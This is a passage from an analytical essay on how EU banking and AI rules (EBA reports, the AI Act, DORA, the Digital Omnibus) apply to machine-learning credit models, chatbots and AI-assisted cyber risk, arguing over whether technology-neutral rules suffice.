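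Shapley values were the most common explainability tool in the EBA's chart, at "40% of respondents", followed by better documentation (28%), graphical tools (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%). These percentages can't be shares of the 14 respondents, because 40% of 14 is 5.6. They fit a total of 25 answers, ten of them for Shapley values, so the EBA probably counted each tool that a respondent mentioned. If so, as many as ten of the 14 may have been using Shapley values or planning to.

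The recommendations in both papers explicitly build on the 2020 report. The EBA recalls its four pillars and elements of trust and then, "along these lines", sets out principles instead of a list of approved algorithms. Banks should:

- make sure that developers and validators have the necessary skills, and that senior management knows which variables drive the ratings
- avoid unnecessary variables, unstructured data (such as free text) and complex methods when simpler choices predict about as well
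- measure how each variable affects the result, check that the relationship makes economic sense and explain it in a short document for everyone who uses the model
- let staff overrule the model for reasons it doesn't already take into account
- keep the model generally stable, and validate it more deeply or more often if it is hard to explain or changes frequently

Explainability is central to this list, but fairness is almost absent. When the EBA asks banks to detect "potential biases", its example is overfitting, a statistical error. In the loan officer example, the IRB rules would not allow the model that imitates the officers' decisions, because an IRB model must estimate default. They could allow the model trained on repayments, with the same approval rates for women and men, as long as the bank had examined the part-time variable.

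The EBA (2023) reported broad support for the recommendations. It kept their substance but softened some of the wording, changing "institutions should avoid" to "institutions are recommended to avoid". It became more specific about updates, making clear that a significant change in how a model ranks borrowers needs the supervisor's approval and that a bank may not split such a change into smaller ones. A bank that retrains its model every month, for example, might move only a few borrowers between grades each time but many over a year. A bank may still let a challenger model retrain itself, because that model doesn't determine capital.

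### What general-purpose AI has overtaken

In 2020 the EBA observed that banks were at an early stage with machine learning and relied mostly on simple models. More than half of the banks surveyed now use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, and the language models behind these systems have billions of parameters. For IRB models, however, most banks still used variants of regression in 2023. This preference for simple models remains sensible, because a bank gains little from a language model if a short equation ranks borrowers equally well.

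The 2020 observation that analytics ran mainly on banks' own core data is also dated. An outside provider usually trains a general-purpose model on text the bank has never seen. Much of the data preparation and modelling happens before the bank is involved, and the bank can't make the training data available for inspection, which transparency in the 2020 sense requires. Unstructured text, which very few respondents used in IRB models in 2023, is the normal input of a language model.

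Explaining an output by its main factors also works poorly for these systems. This method suits a model that calculates a score from a list of variables, but a chatbot doesn't produce its answers to customers from such a list. Staff can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but the reply is more generated text and may not match how the system produced the first answer.

Traceability, by contrast, has become more important. In 2018 the EBA worried that supervisors would be unsure which version of a continuously learning credit model was in use. A bank that uses a general-purpose model can face the same uncertainty, because the provider may update the model even if the bank changes nothing.

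## Whether technology-neutral rules are enough for AI

Most of the rules that bind a bank when a provider updates its language model are technology-neutral. They require the bank to control its suppliers, test its systems and answer for its decisions whatever technology it uses. The EBA's 2017 discussion paper did not mention this principle, but many respondents asked for it, and the EBA adopted it in the Roadmap. The respondents wanted rules that would let a firm replace one technology with another without becoming locked into one company's products.

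The EBA named three ways to pursue technological neutrality. The EBA and legislators can keep the principle in mind when they review existing rules and draft new ones. Licensing authorities can accommodate new technology, for example through sandboxes, while keeping entry conditions robust and consistent. Supervisors can share what they know about assessing new technologies, so that unfamiliarity doesn't make them too strict or too lenient in their daily work.

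As an example, the EBA cited its 2017 recommendations on outsourcing to cloud providers, which cover a single technology. In *Designing a Regulatory and Supervisory Roadmap for FinTech*, a speech he gave as the EBA's chair six days before the Roadmap came out, Enria (2018) explained that a bank may use the cloud if it controls the operational risks as well as it would in-house. Its senior managers remain responsible. The standard is the same in both cases, and the recommendations explain how to meet it in the cloud. Neutrality in the EBA's sense therefore allows guidance on AI, as long as the guidance holds AI to the same standard as the alternatives.

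The more general a rule is, the more room firms and supervisors have to apply it differently. Enria illustrated this drawback of technology neutrality with the rules on access to payment accounts. Detailed technical specifications would have given every bank in the EU the same interface, but would also have tied them all to one technology. The EBA left the specifications out and referred to international standards instead.

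### "Same rules" is a different demand

The banks' slogan "same activities, same risks, same rules, same supervision" is about treating all providers of a service equally, whereas technology neutrality is about the means they use. A law that made every lender use paper contracts would treat firms equally but would not be neutral. Conversely, letting only banks take deposits is neutral if they can use any software they like, even though it treats firms differently. According to Enria, traditional banks pressed for the same rules, while the calls for neutrality came largely from newcomers.

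The EBA had agreed with the banks about consumer risks but wanted to judge a firm's risk of failure by its whole business. Enria explained that when a bank combines deposits with lending, it creates money and supplies the economy with cash on demand, so its failure can spread. A payment firm may compete for the same customers without doing either. In his view, supervising payment firms like banks would burden small start-ups and could give weak firms credibility they don't deserve.

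Enria conceded that risk can return to the banks through their ties with such firms. A bank that owns or sponsors a FinTech firm may feel obliged to rescue it, as banks did with their securitisation vehicles in the financial crisis. Looking at the whole firm can therefore justify stricter as well as lighter treatment. But it does little to justify different rules for the credit models of banks and other lenders, because a wrong score does an applicant the same harm whether or not the lender takes deposits.

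### The case for relying on existing rules

The argument that banks need few or no new rules for AI rests on three claims:

1. The risks of AI are forms of risks that banks already manage.
2. Existing rules on governance, outsourcing, lending and information technology cover those risks.
3. Supervisors are able to apply those rules to AI.

On 25 November 2025 the European Parliament largely accepted the conclusion, by 426 votes to 182 with 39 abstentions. Its resolution, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), calls financial legislation "mainly sufficient to cover AI deployment in its current form" and warns that more legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. But it also contains objections to all three claims.

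Many AI risks look familiar. A wrong credit score is a model error, a provider's breakdown is an outsourcing problem, and a chatbot that misleads a customer raises the same concern as an employee who does. But Parliament found that large language models add significant risks that are hard to measure, such as false outputs even when the training data is good. It also feared that investment advice services built on similar models would push customers towards the same decisions.

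False information and herd behaviour are both old problems, which is an argument for relying on existing rules. But a category as broad as "operational risk" can cover almost anything, so it matters more whether the old controls still work. A bank can monitor an adviser by listening to a sample of calls and retraining the adviser if necessary, but a chatbot can repeat one error to thousands of customers before anyone reviews a sample.

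Existing rules cover some of these risks better than others. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on information technology risk in financial firms, is a difficult case because it requires exit strategies for leaving a technology provider. Parliament asked the Commission and the ESAs to assess whether these strategies are feasible for AI models that run on an outside provider's systems, since most firms depend on a few providers, many of them outside the EU. If a bank moves its chatbot to another developer's model, the answers change and the bank has to test the system again, whereas records moved to a new cloud stay the same.

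Parliament was also concerned that there were too many rules. It said that financial law overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and that supervisors interpret the same provisions differently. Overlapping rules can still leave gaps. For example, a bank may have to document the same model under two laws and still have no workable way to replace it.

Parliament's conclusion also applied only to AI "in its current form", and its resolution described general-purpose AI in finance as largely still being tested. The EBA's September 2025 figures had already shown wider use, so from the start the conclusion had less support for general-purpose AI than for conventional machine learning.

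The claim about supervisors is the weakest. Parliament noted that supervisors lack AI-specific expertise and adequate tools for assessing advanced models. Banks also struggle to apply general standards. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, a law-firm summary, the ECB found that only a few firms effectively applied data management standards and adjusted them to AI models.

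This objection also applies to AI-specific rules. Under the AI Act, financial authorities are the recommended enforcers for high-risk systems in financial services, so a supervisor that can't assess a model under banking law will struggle to assess it under the AI Act. The EBA's third route, sharing knowledge among supervisors, is relevant to both kinds of rules.

### Credit scoring

The AI Act classes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. The EBA had already dealt with automated lending in its guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, published on 29 May 2020. It set the guidelines to apply from 30 June 2021, with transitional arrangements until June 2024.

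Many respondents found the draft guidelines too prescriptive, particularly for small online loans, where lenders rely heavily on automated tools. AFME's *EBA consultation on draft guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, a banking industry response, raised the possibility that higher-risk borrowers might be excluded from credit. In its analysis of the responses, the EBA (2020) clarified that banks can use automated models for small loans if the models meet certain governance requirements.

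*Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*, an entry in the online reference work Open Risk Manual, summarises the provisions on technology. A bank should cover the technology's risks in its ordinary risk controls, in proportion to how much it uses the technology and how complex the methods are. Its management body needs a sufficient understanding of the technology's limitations and its effect on lending, and the bank has to understand the underlying models. According to another entry, *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, the documentation should cover the method, assumptions and data, an approach to detecting and preventing bias, and how the bank uses the results. The bank should also document how it monitors the effect of automated decisions on the quality of its loans.

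These provisions apply to a simple scorecard as well as to a neural network, but they are less neutral between models and people. PayTechLaw, a legal commentary site, discussed the draft under the heading "Technology as a risk". The criticism is partly justified, because biased loan officers may do as much harm as a biased model, yet the provisions on automated models don't apply to them. But a model applies the same mistake to every applicant, while loan officers differ from one another, so a specific check on models is reasonable.

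The guidelines apply the "same rules" to banks and non-bank lenders only in part. Respondents feared that borrowers would move to lenders outside the guidelines. The EBA applied its section on loan origination procedures to non-bank lenders covered by the EU's consumer and mortgage credit directives. But it did not extend to those lenders the section on internal governance, which contains the provisions on technology and models.

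The AI Act, by contrast, covers banks and other lenders alike, but only if they use AI. In its resolution, Parliament places systems that speed up or approximate traditional methods, such as logistic regression, outside the legal definition of AI. *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cautions that whether a system meets the definition depends on the facts, especially where a lender combines statistics with automated inference or decision-making. The table shows the result for three lenders that score consumers.

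| Lender and model | EBA provisions on automated models | AI Act high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with a random forest | Apply | Will apply |
| Bank with a plain logistic regression | Apply | Probably will not apply |
| Non-bank lender with a random forest | Do not apply directly | Will apply |

All three lenders could wrongly refuse the same applicant. The guidelines treat the two banks alike but do not apply to the non-bank lender. The AI Act covers that lender but may not cover the bank that uses a regression model. Neither is neutral in every respect, but together they cover more of these lenders than either does alone.

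### Mapping the AI Act onto banking law

In January 2025, the EBA set up a workstream to compare the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with the corresponding provisions of banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* (2025) lists the capital requirements regulation and the directives on consumer credit, mortgages and payment services among the laws the EBA compared with the AI Act.

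The EBA published its findings on 21 November 2025. It found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and the financial rules, and described the Act as complementary to them. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although it acknowledged that banks might need some effort to integrate the two frameworks. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to support cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and to contribute to the Commission's work on applying the Act.

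The finding is useful to a bank that wants to know whether it can obey both laws at once. It is weaker evidence that the laws are enough, since two consistent laws can leave the same problem unsolved. Under the guidelines, for example, a bank needs an approach to detecting bias, and under the AI Act it will need data practices that serve the same purpose, but neither limits the gap in approval rates between women and men. Hogan Lovells objects that the absence of significant contradictions doesn't mean the frameworks "integrate seamlessly". The mapping also focused on credit scoring, so it provides little evidence about customer-service chatbots or agents that make payments.

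Lenders also have more time to comply. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities.

Systems already on the market or in service by December 2027 will come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that supplies a scoring system to one bank in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks without meeting the duties. The law does not explicitly settle whether retraining a model on new loans counts as a significant design change. Until December 2027, and possibly much longer for unchanged systems, rules that don't single out AI will be the main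 protection for loan applicants.

The Omnibus also made it easier to test models for ethnic bias despite the GDPR's limits on sensitive data. The AI Act already contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council extended it to firms that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI. A bank using the exception must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The exception allows users of high-risk systems to run the check but does not require them to. Even so, it is a clear case of a rule written for AI allowing something that the general rule prevented.

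### Frontier AI and cyberattacks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software very quickly. Defenders can use them too, but unlike attackers, they have to test a repair before installing it. The EBA warned about the risk in spring 2026. On 25 June the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) followed on 31 July with *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026).

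In the statement, the ESAs call DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" and describe the regulatory framework as "technology-neutral". They then suggest measures against AI-assisted attacks in three areas:

- **Prevention:** keeping complete inventories of systems, limiting access, removing unnecessary points of entry and repairing weaknesses sooner.
- **Detection:** moving from periodic checks to continuous monitoring, and looking for unusual behaviour as well as known attack patterns.
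- **Management:** preparing for several systems to fail at once, protecting backups and keeping the bank's board continuously informed.

An annex gives 16 examples of such measures. It adds no requirements, and the ESAs caution against treating it as a comprehensive checklist. Small firms with simple systems can do less than large ones.

Combining a neutral framework with AI-specific advice is consistent with the EBA's approach to the cloud. Most of the recommended measures are established security practices carried out faster. For example, repairing serious software weaknesses once a month may have been adequate when attackers needed weeks to exploit them, but it is inadequate if they need only hours. The bank's duty to manage the risk is the same, but meeting it now requires faster repairs. A law that had prescribed monthly repairs would now be out of date, so cybersecurity is probably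 the best example of neutral rules working as intended.

The flexibility makes it harder to know how quickly a bank must make repairs, and two supervisors could reach different answers for similar banks. Rushing is also risky, since a faulty repair can bring down the system it was supposed to protect. The ESAs therefore pair automated repairs with testing and plans for reversing them, but set no deadline.

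Banks had also fallen short of the existing standards before frontier AI increased the risks. The ECB told the chief executives of significant banks to promptly address open findings from earlier inspections, reviews and its 2024 cyber-resilience stress test. A new rule would do little for a bank that hasn't fixed the problems its supervisor found under existing rules.

Rules for banks can't control the models that attackers use, even if supervisors enforce those rules well. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by giving developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk duties that include documentation and cybersecurity. The Act regulates a named technology, so it is hard to call it technology-neutral, as the ESAs' description of the framework implies it is. It is also the part of the framework that could make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model from its developer.

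DORA also gives the ESAs oversight of technology providers that are critical to the financial sector. The ESAs have asked relevant providers how they are managing the new risks and have begun adding AI to their examination methods. They expect to assess the providers' preparedness in their 2027 examinations.
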